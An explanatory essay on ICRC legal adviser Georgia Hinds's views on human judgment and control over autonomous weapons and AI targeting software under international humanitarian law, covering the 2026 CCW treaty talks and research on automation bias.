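# Georgia Hinds on human judgment, control and accountability in the law of war

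## Georgia Hinds, the rules on attacks and the treaty talks

Georgia Hinds is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. She works on autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and other new technologies of warfare. According to *Georgia Hinds*, her contributor page on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she previously advised the Australian government on international law, practised commercial law in Brisbane, Sydney and Singapore, and served as a reservist officer in the Australian Army.

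Her subject is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and how it applies when machines do part of the work of finding and choosing targets. She argues, roughly, that the rules protecting civilians call for judgments that people must make in the circumstances of each attack, and that people stay responsible for those judgments whatever tools they use. She does not present this as a personal theory, and much of it is close to what the ICRC argues as an institution, so it takes some care to distinguish her views from the ICRC's.

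The public record is small and spans about seven months. Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, a post on the ICRC's blog, examined the claimed benefits of AI in military planning. Ruben Stewart is a military adviser at the ICRC, and the post lists both writers with their job titles. In May 2024 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law, published a longer report. Hinds's share in that report is less clear. The Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) names the Academy's researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl as the drafter, with contributions from Hinds and her ICRC colleague Neil Davison, and traces the themes to two expert workshops.

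The only piece that is hers alone is *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (Hinds, 2024), an April essay for the international law blog Opinio Juris. She wrote it under a notice that the views were her own and did not commit the ICRC. The last item, Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), is an interview from the end of May in which she speaks as an ICRC adviser and mostly says "we".

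She seems to have published little or nothing under her own name since. In December 2026 her Opinio Juris author page listed only one essay. A year earlier, the ICRC's page listed only the 2023 post and gave her job as legal adviser in Geneva. It is uncertain whether she still holds that job.

Her employer's position explains much about how she writes. The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a private organisation under Swiss law with offices in more than 90 countries. States have given it tasks through the Geneva Conventions, including visiting prisoners of war, and it also follows new weapons and advises on how the law applies to them. To reach prisoners and the wounded, it needs the consent of whoever controls the territory, which often means both sides of the same war, and it protects that access by keeping its criticism private. When Swissinfo asked Hinds about reports that the Israeli army had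 used software to pick targets in Gaza, she said the ICRC generally does not comment in public on specific uses of weapons in ongoing conflicts, because it raises such matters confidentially with the parties. Its silence about a strike is therefore not evidence that its lawyers think the strike was lawful. For the same reason, her published work offers general tests and almost no verdicts on current wars. The 2023 post does discuss particular strikes, but they are past ones, such as the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

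### The rules on attacks

The most important rules here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Some military powers, including the United States, never joined it. The core rules on attacks still bind those states as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Lawyers writing about military AI often cite both the treaty and customary law, as an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* does for the rule of distinction.

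Distinction, the basic rule in Article 48, means that an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and only for as long as they do. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A grain warehouse, for example, is a civilian object, and nobody may bomb it. If an army moves artillery shells into it, it can become a lawful target. If the army moves the shells out again, the warehouse regains its protection, although it looks the same from the air. When it is unclear whether a house, a school or a place of worship is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires the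 attacker to presume that it is not.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose an enemy fuel truck has stopped in a crowded market. The truck is a military objective, but if a bomb would kill forty shoppers and the gain is one tank of diesel, the attack is unlawful. If the truck were the last fuel supply of an armoured column about to overrun a town, people would disagree about whether the attack was lawful. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The test is what a commander could reasonably expect before the attack, so the actual outcome does not by itself settle whether the decision was lawful.

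Article 57, on precautions, governs how an attacker reaches a decision. Those who conduct military operations must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. So a commander who plans to destroy a bridge based on yesterday's drone footage should look again today if she can, consider a smaller bomb and a strike at three in the morning, and abort if a bus drives onto the bridge.

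Hinds draws attention to the reach of this last set of duties. Constant care applies to military operations generally, including troop movements, searches and the siting of bases, so it covers planning long before anyone releases a weapon. She also stresses that these are positive obligations. Taking precautions requires a commander to seek out information, not just refrain from something as a prohibition would, and the commander's decision is judged against the information reasonably available from all sources at the time.

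None of the four articles states outright that a human being must make each assessment, though it is easy to see why someone might think the rules require one. A sensor cannot measure what is "excessive" or "feasible", and the status of the warehouse depends on what someone is doing inside it this week. Article 57 comes closest, because it places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 1977 that could only have meant people. The rest of Hinds's argument depends on how much of the planning and deciding those people may hand to a machine while still meeting their duties.

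### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

In the Swissinfo interview, Hinds listed three military uses of AI: cyber and information operations, weapon systems, and tools that inform military decisions. Her work concerns the last two, which people often conflate in public debate.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, a general pattern such as a shape or a heat signature. For example, an operator might send a drone to circle over a stretch of road, set to hit anything with the outline and engine heat of a tank. She has chosen a kind of target and an area, but not the particular vehicle or the moment of the strike, and she may never learn what the drone hit. The ICRC says in *A key opportunity to prevent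 the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

Stewart and Hinds describe a decision support system as a computer tool that displays, combines or analyses data, and sometimes makes recommendations or predictions, to help people decide. The system does not fire anything itself. An officer might get a ranked list of buildings that the software links to enemy activity, pick one, and order an attack. At least formally, the officer chooses which building to attack.

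The difference matters first because human judgment can fail at a different point in each case. With the drone, the worry is that the operator has to judge an attack before its circumstances exist. What she concluded about the road at noon may be false at two o'clock, when the weapon finds a matching target. With the list, somebody knows at the time which building is at stake, but she may not really be judging the attack at all. An officer who approves each name within a few seconds is perhaps not very different from the operator who launches the drone. But the legal question for the drone is whether its user can foresee and limit what it will do, while for the list it is whether it was reasonable to rely on what the software produced.

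The second reason is that the treaty talks cover only autonomous weapons. Even if they had succeeded completely, an army could still have used targeting software of the kind reported in Gaza, subject only to the general law. Military AI more broadly has a separate, much less extensive diplomatic process, which includes a General Assembly resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, according to EuroDIG's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

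### The treaty talks

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States add a protocol to it for each type of weapon. The ICRC often cites Protocol IV as a precedent, because it banned blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them widely. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade, more recently in a group of governmental experts. They decide by consensus, so in practice every member has a veto.

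In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In May 2024 Hinds told Swissinfo that a clear majority of states now favoured binding rules, and that the ICRC was therefore "optimistic" about getting an effective treaty by 2026. The ICRC wanted the treaty to ban some of these weapons, mainly unpredictable ones and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

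She was right about the majority. On 6 November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, the third in three years (de Silva de Alwis, 2026, *The Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches*). The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, not in the plenary Assembly. Such resolutions carry political weight but are not binding, and they do not lift the consensus rule in Geneva.

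In June 2026 the ICRC was asking states to use the CCW's Review Conference in November to launch negotiations on a new protocol, though it had once hoped to see them finished by that year. It could point to a detailed draft, the "rolling text" assembled by the chair of the expert group. But in September the group adopted a report that treaty supporters considered badly weakened.

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November and was due to end that Friday, but it ran into the early hours of Saturday. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

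*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports from the closed meetings is corridor talk. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and during the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Løvold, Russia objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

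States adopted a commitment to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published after the talks closed, describes the result as two more years of discussion, with 2028 as the target for a possible accord and no commitment to binding rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that one could see the glass as half empty, as campaigners mostly did. They blamed Russia and the United States, and Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments have done this before, negotiating the bans on anti-personnel mines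 and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably not bind the states whose weapons most worry its supporters.

Three days after the conference closed, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, insisted that no weapon or technology should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. For now, the law that would secure this is that of 1977 and the custom around it. Hinds had told Swissinfo that this law is "technology-neutral" and applies to any weapon, so in that sense there is no regulatory gap. She also wanted a treaty to give armies and developers clearer guidance on how the existing rules apply and to meet ethical and security concerns that those rules leave open. The diplomats in Geneva spent part of their week on much the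 same point. One disputed draft would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and add new rules only "where necessary".

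## A weapon that selects its own targets

The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, makes the fullest legal argument for keeping people in charge of autonomous weapons. Hinds has not published a version of her own. The ICRC has since reissued the paper with an executive summary and small edits, and updated its web page in March 2026. The paper lists no individual authors, so it doesn't show what, if anything, Hinds drafted. It is consistent with her comments to Swissinfo in May 2024, when she said that commanders remain responsible for the lawfulness of an attack whatever technology they use, and that a key concern was losing control over the effects of weapons.

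### The argument in five steps

1. The rules on attacks bind people, as the wording of Article 57 suggests, and states and armed groups can act only through human beings. Software can do technical work, such as matching a heat signature. A person still has to determine whether the attack is lawful, and whether the software is good enough for the purpose.
2. Whether a person or object is a lawful target depends on context and can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants them for personal gain, he keeps his protection. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and loses it. The two thefts could look identical from the air.
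3. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know who or what will trigger it, or exactly when and where.
4. The user must therefore judge every possible strike at activation. That covers the whole area and the whole period in which the weapon is active, including any relevant changes she can reasonably foresee.
5. Nobody can do this for an open-ended set of strikes. It is feasible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings, which reduce the possible outcomes to a number that a person can think through.

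The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what counts as an "attack". The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone switches it on or when a vehicle sets it off two hours later. It considers each selection and strike a separate attack that begins at activation. It argues partly that people must make the legal assessments and nobody makes any once the weapon is running, so people must make them beforehand. A sceptic could reply that this assumes what is in dispute. The ICRC's other reason seems stronger. A 1996 protocol on landmines already applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

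None of this requires a human decision at each strike. Warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and the ICRC counts these as autonomous weapons but does not want to abolish them. During the expert group's session in early September 2026, the ICRC's delegate told states that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate.

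The user's duties continue after activation, since she must still call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC concludes from this that an attacker cannot excuse a failure to intervene by saying the weapon was too fast. If a slower weapon would have let someone check the target or warn civilians, and using it was feasible, the rules on precautions may require it.

### A weapon set to strike trucks

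One of the ICRC's examples is a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks of the same shape. The ICRC gives no numbers, so the figures here are invented to show how the risk builds up.

Suppose 10 trucks in a district are carrying soldiers and 200 similar trucks are civilian. Each drives past the weapon's sensors once, and the weapon has enough ammunition for all of them. It recognises 95% of the military trucks and mistakes 2% of the civilian trucks for military ones. The expected number of strikes is then:

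- military trucks: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- civilian trucks: 200 × 0.02 = 4

So about 4 strikes in every 13 or 14, or roughly 30%, hit civilian trucks. This would surprise anyone who had read only the test results. On a test range with 100 trucks of each kind, the same weapon would make 97 strikes and get 2 of them wrong. It does much worse in the district because civilian trucks are much more common there. If shelling starts nearby and 1,000 civilian trucks pass through instead of 200, the weapon hits 20 of them, which is about two thirds of all its strikes. The officer who activates the weapon has to anticipate that change too, if it is reasonably foreseeable.

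On the ICRC's reading, she may not activate the weapon at all, because using it against military vehicles when she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. With these figures, she expects four strikes on civilian vehicles.

Better recognition would reduce that number, perhaps to almost nothing. But suppose a weapon could identify, without error, the ten trucks that were carrying soldiers at noon. One of them drops off its soldiers at one o'clock and goes back to hauling vegetables. Like the warehouse that held artillery shells, the truck regains its protection when its military use ends, so if the weapon destroys it at two o'clock, it destroys a civilian object. A better sensor might detect that the soldiers had left, but it would have more difficulty determining whether the driver was on his way to collect more, because that depends on what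 the enemy intends.

Or suppose the driver stops, climbs out and raises his hands. If he is surrendering, the law protects him from that moment, but soldiers have no single agreed way to signal surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC adds that a soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look to a sensor much like one raising his rifle to fire.

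An enemy submarine is an easier target for such a weapon. It is a military objective by nature, as tanks, warships and military radars are, so its status does not depend on how it is being used at the time. Its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel also make it unlikely that a merchant ship would set off the weapon. Some risk remains because a submarine's crew can also surrender, and the ICRC claims only that the risk is lower with targets of this kind.

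Proportionality makes the truck case harder still, even when the weapon hits the right trucks. One truck might be carrying ammunition along an empty road to an assault that starts in an hour. Another might be parked outside a bakery with thirty people in the queue, while its soldiers wait for orders. Striking the first would probably be lawful and striking the second probably would not, but when the officer activates the weapon, she does not know which truck it will strike. She also has to consider reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as a fire that cuts the power to a water pump.

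She cannot add up the value of all ten trucks and set it against the total expected harm. The trucks are on unrelated trips, so the advantage from each strike has to justify the harm from that strike. Several states say that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes, such as when an army launches several autonomous weapons at radars to break open an air-defence system. The four civilian trucks do not belong in this calculation, because proportionality concerns harm incidental to attacking a military objective, and those four strikes have no military objective.

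### The proposed bans and limits

The first of the two treaty bans the ICRC wants would cover unpredictable weapons, those whose functioning and effects a user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Such a user cannot judge the possible strikes, and the ICRC compares using the weapon to "blind firing". The ban is aimed at weapons whose machine-learning software can change how they work after activation, and at some swarms, whose members may together behave in ways nobody designed.

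The second ban would cover anti-personnel weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people directly. A person's legal status can change faster than a truck's, and the change can be harder to see. A wounded soldier may be lying still, gesturing incoherently or crawling towards the enemy for help, and in each case he is protected. If an army sent out swarms of weapons that could not recognise this, it might also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these anti-personnel weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. That is weaker than saying that existing law already prohibits them all, which helps explain why the ICRC wants a new rule. Its model is the 1997 treaty that banned landmines triggered by people but not anti-vehicle mines.

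All other autonomous weapons would face limits, each of which reduces the user's uncertainty at activation. Restricting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature narrows what the weapon can hit, and limits on duration and area narrow when and where it can strike. A cap on the number of strikes means that a person has to reassess the situation before the weapon continues. Keeping the weapon away from civilians and civilian objects removes most of the difficulty of judging proportionality. To deal with unforeseen changes, a person should, as far as feasible, be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

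The truck weapon would fail the first limit, because the trucks are military objectives only because of how they are used. A weapon would probably pass if it were set to attack tanks and were active for an hour over a valley that civilians had left, with an operator watching.

These limits are fairly close to what armies have been doing. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a supervisor who can step in. Landmines are the major exception. In 2024 Hinds told Swissinfo that armed forces were still piloting or overseeing their weapons remotely, even drones advertised as able to operate autonomously. The ICRC worries that this restraint is weakening as armies develop swarms and drones that can loiter over an area and attack a wider range of targets.

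States have not accepted the most distinctive parts of the proposal. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, the ICRC complained that the draft before the expert group contained no ban on anti-personnel weapons and no longer included an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. It offered wording for both. It still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, perhaps because it expected nothing better from a forum that works by consensus. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, after the November conference, still called for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel weapons.

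### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually sum up their demand as "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36, named after the article of Additional Protocol I on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the term into the debate in 2013. It caught on partly because few governments would oppose meaningful control, and a government could endorse the phrase without saying how much control it meant.

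The ICRC's limits partly define "meaningful human control". On this account, control is meaningful if the person who activates the weapon knows enough about it, and has restricted it enough, to make the judgments the law requires and act on them. The ICRC used the term during the November conference, in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement urging states to act. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the term and the negotiators' phrase as alternatives, and says that how a text characterises the control matters more than which term it uses.

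The negotiators' phrase has kept changing. The expert group's December *Rolling Text* (2025) used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July 2026 draft required human judgement and control, and listed measures to secure them. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep that paragraph, including its provision for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". In early September, the chair suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgment".

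The United Nations transcript shows that delegations spent much of an afternoon on the change in word order. Israel welcomed it because the old order could suggest continuous human control over a running weapon. The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Norway and Pakistan preferred the old order. Pakistan's delegate feared "control" without "human" in front of it might be taken to include a machine controlling itself.

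The more important dispute was about the next sentence of the chair's text, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Ireland wanted to add that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Suppose the officer with the truck weapon decides at noon, in good faith and on good information, that only military trucks will come through, and at two o'clock she sees a column of refugees approaching. She has arguably done all that the chair's wording requires, but Ireland's addition would also require that she be able to call the weapon off. Norway backed Ireland on the main point, because constant care means reassessing as circumstances change. Singapore objected that nobody could meaningfully intervene in an air-defence system that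 has seconds to respond. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not demand constant control, only that a person be able to apply a judgment whenever the law requires her to make one.

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September and presented it as a compromise, according to the United Nations transcript of that day's session. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, according to United Nations (2026), but its members did not all agree on what the text requires. Türkiye, for example, had said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

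A US Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase does not mention control, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive sets up reviews for certain autonomous weapons but does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. In March 2026 a Reuters report in ThePrint listed the United States and Russia among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient.

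The United States and the ICRC both start from the premise that persons, not weapons, must comply with the law, a point for which Stewart and Hinds cite the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* in their 2023 post. The ICRC infers that there must be strict limits on what a person may switch on. American lawyers infer that a weapon need not be able to make legal judgments, as long as people use it lawfully. Both inferences are reasonable. They differ on how much a person can responsibly judge in advance, which the premise does not settle.

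### The objection from lawful results

Perhaps human judgment matters only because it has been the means of making attacks lawful. If a machine hit the right targets and spared civilians more reliably than soldiers do, it is hard to see why its method should matter legally. Israel's delegate took a similar position in the September debate recorded by the United Nations, arguing that the text should address the legal outcome IHL requires, not the process for reaching it, and that IHL does not separately require human determination.

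The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that humans can exercise their judgment in deciding to deploy them. Kevin Jon Heller, also a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, as real soldiers in combat rarely do. The truck example would support Heller if tired soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fired on 5% of the civilian trucks. They would hit ten, compared with the weapon's four, so insisting on using soldiers would lead to more civilian deaths.

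The ICRC answers that the judgments are qualitative, and that nobody can reduce them entirely to a formula or to values coded into a target profile. This is more convincing for some judgments than for others. Whether a truck is carrying soldiers is a matter of fact, so engineers can check a machine's answers. They have no correct answer to check against when the question is whether killing thirty people in a bakery queue would be "excessive" in relation to destroying one truck. Engineers could train software to imitate the decisions of experienced commanders, but they would have to choose the commanders, and somebody would still have to decide whether the result was acceptable in this war and on this day.

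Treating IHL as a set of required results is also difficult because the duties to verify a target and to weigh the expected harm apply before anyone knows the result. An officer who shells a village without looking, and by luck hits only soldiers, has still broken the law. A machine's good record could make it reasonable for an officer to rely on it, and could count heavily when she chooses between weapons, but she would still have to decide whether the record applies to the road in front of her.

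The objection does succeed against a stronger claim the ICRC also makes, that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture such as surrender. That claim could become false as sensors and software improve. If a weapon could recognise surrender and injury at least as well as an infantryman, much of the legal case for banning anti-personnel weapons would no longer hold. The ICRC would then have to rely more on its ethical objections, which the position paper leaves aside, and on the fear it expressed in its August working paper that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

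## Software that recommends targets to a commander

An officer using a decision support system can look at the target before anyone attacks it, unlike the person who switched on the truck weapon. The danger is that she approves the target without really judging it. Hinds has written more about this problem than about autonomous weapons, mainly in the 2023 post with Stewart and in her own 2024 essay.

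### From recommendation to strike

In a hypothetical case, a brigade's software identifies a three-storey building as the probable headquarters of an enemy unit, with a score of 87%. It has combined three days of phone locations, drone pictures of vehicles outside and a two-year-old city map. The commander has until evening to decide whether to attack it.

Hinds thinks the commander should first ask whether the task suits the software. Such systems help when the data are good and the goal is clear, but can make decisions worse when either is missing. Software is well suited to noticing that the same eight phones spend every night in one building, but much less suited to working out why. The owners might be running a battle, or they might be sleeping there because the building has a generator. Hinds doubts that software can reliably infer why people do what they do. She expects predictions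 about the enemy to be worse than predictions about one's own forces, because the enemy supplies little good data and tries to mislead. She also warns that a system that worked in one war may fail in the next, or later in the same one. She is more comfortable with using software for "weaponeering", the matching of munitions to targets, because armies have test data on what their bombs do.

The 87% may be a fair measure of how closely the phone pattern resembles those of earlier headquarters and still give the commander little information about who is in this building.

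She also needs to know what data the output is based on, how old and reliable they are, and how much weight each source carries. Here the weak point is the map, which doesn't show a clinic that opened on the ground floor last month.

Hinds explains this problem by comparing the software with no-strike lists, the registers that armed forces keep of objects they must not attack. A list speeds up checking, but it is only as accurate as its last update. It also usually covers only objects with special legal protection, such as hospitals, or objects that the army has restricted by policy. Most civilian objects, including nearly every house and bakery in a city, will never appear on it, so an object's absence from the list does not make it a military objective. Similarly, the absence of a clinic from the map in the example shows only that nobody entered one.

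A no-strike list generally draws on a few databases, which a person could check, but Hinds points out that a decision support system may draw on too many for its user to verify. She concludes that this makes it even more important for users to understand the underlying data. That is hard for a commander who has only until evening. Hinds suggests that the commander might consult a technical expert, and that designers could give critical data, such as the no-strike list, priority over everything else. But most of that work has to happen before the battle, so much of the duty probably falls on the people who buy, test and configure the system.

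The duty to seek out information also requires the commander to look beyond the software. Hinds notes that many military manuals require the "best possible intelligence". In the example, a drone could observe the building again at noon, and a staff officer could search online for clinics in the district.

Cross-checking helps only if one source can be wrong when another is right. Suppose phone analysis and a human informant are each wrong about a building one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. A second program that uses the same phone data might be wrong in nearly all the same cases as the first, so their agreement would add almost no evidence. Hinds therefore prefers different kinds of intelligence to more of the same kind.

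Hinds thinks it unlikely that a commander could reasonably rely on one system's output alone, especially in deliberate targeting, when planners have time to gather other evidence. If a commander did, she would judge the decision against all the other information that was reasonably available, including the clinic's web page. She implicitly gives more leeway to a commander whose troops are under fire. That is realistic, because the law requires only what is feasible, but it weakens the check under time pressure, when people are most inclined to trust a machine's output.

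### When the law might favour the software

Hinds does not oppose these tools, and accepts that they may help a commander gather and combine information, choose a less harmful weapon, and so meet her legal duties. She also reports an argument that the law might require an army to use such a system if it already has one and can feasibly use it. The argument is plausible for some tasks. If software could show within a minute that a smaller bomb would destroy the target and spare the house next door, a commander who did not use it could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. Hinds says only that the law "might" require this, and adds that it does not oblige armies to possess highly sophisticated means of reconnaissance.

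She and Stewart also mentioned tools built specifically to protect civilians, such as software that alerts troops to nearby civilians or recognises protective emblems.

*Deciding under algorithms*, by the independent legal researcher Geairon (2026), takes the idea further with the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a model of the grid, a commander knows that a blackout will harm civilians but can say little about how long it will last or whom it will affect. A model could estimate the duration and identify the hospitals and pumping stations that would lose power. The commander would then find it hard to argue later that this harm was unforeseeable, so the software may increase what the law expects of her. Geairon also warns that such models miss things like improvised repairs and informal supply routes, and that a precise-looking estimate can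 hide these gaps.

Better software does not help if the policy behind it is unlawful. If an army counted every man of fighting age in a district as a fighter, a better system would find more of these men faster. Hinds made the general point at the end of her essay, and the ICRC's *FAQ* (2026) on military AI repeats it in nearly the same words.

### Speed and understanding

Armies often want this software because it is fast. Stewart and Hinds argued that speed has a drawback, because extra time lets people see more, understand more and develop more options. To show how time helps people see more, they cited the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, in which an American drone killed ten civilians during the evacuation of the city. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". A pattern of life is a picture of who comes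 and goes around a place, and when. Observers have to build it in real time. Old footage would not have replaced it in Kabul, because the Taliban takeover had just disrupted people's routines.

Stewart and Hinds use the Kabul strike to illustrate lost time, without claiming that software chose the car or that a program failed. The example is imperfect because American crews had followed the car for about eight hours. The Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The crews watched men load containers that probably held water, and thought they held explosives. More time might have helped, but only if someone had been willing to reconsider that interpretation.

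The argument about understanding is stronger. Staff officers who draw up a plan learn why the alternatives are worse and which roads civilians are using. A commander who receives a finished plan from software has not learned any of this, so she is less able to notice what is wrong with it. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In a fast AI workflow, the alternatives may disappear before she sees anything, so she could study the final list carefully and still not know what was missing.

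Supporters of the technology reply that faster analysis leaves more time for care, because the commander can wait longer before deciding to shoot if software does the tedious work. Stewart and Hinds answer that this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time throughout the process and not only at the end. They are right about steps that teach people something, but converting map coordinates teaches people little about a neighbourhood, so an army can automate it and gain time with little loss.

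Commanders may not use the time that software saves to take more care. Suppose a staff needs six hours to prepare a target, and software cuts this to ten minutes. The commander could have someone watch the target for the remaining five hours and fifty minutes, or she could have the staff prepare 36 targets in the same six hours.

Armies tend to advertise the second kind of gain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions but that AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds. His statement does not specify how long those humans look at each target, or how much they know about it when they decide.

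### Do people trust the machine too much?

Stewart and Hinds support their warning about automation bias with one military case and one medical experiment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, and a later investigation found that the military had trained operators to trust the software.

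That finding concerns the operators' training at least as much as their psychology. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) point out that if procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who set those procedures are at fault. As an example of the opposite error, they cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

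Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the medical experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

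| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are large, and experience only partly protected people from them. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

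In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without a commercial tool and again six weeks later with it. For cancers that the tool had missed, the share they detected fell from 71% to 39%. For healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The readers therefore seem to have been more vulnerable to a missing alarm than to a false one. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with the tool's errors. Still, the pattern is worrying for targeting, because officers may not look twice at something the software has not flagged, such as a clinic missing from the map.

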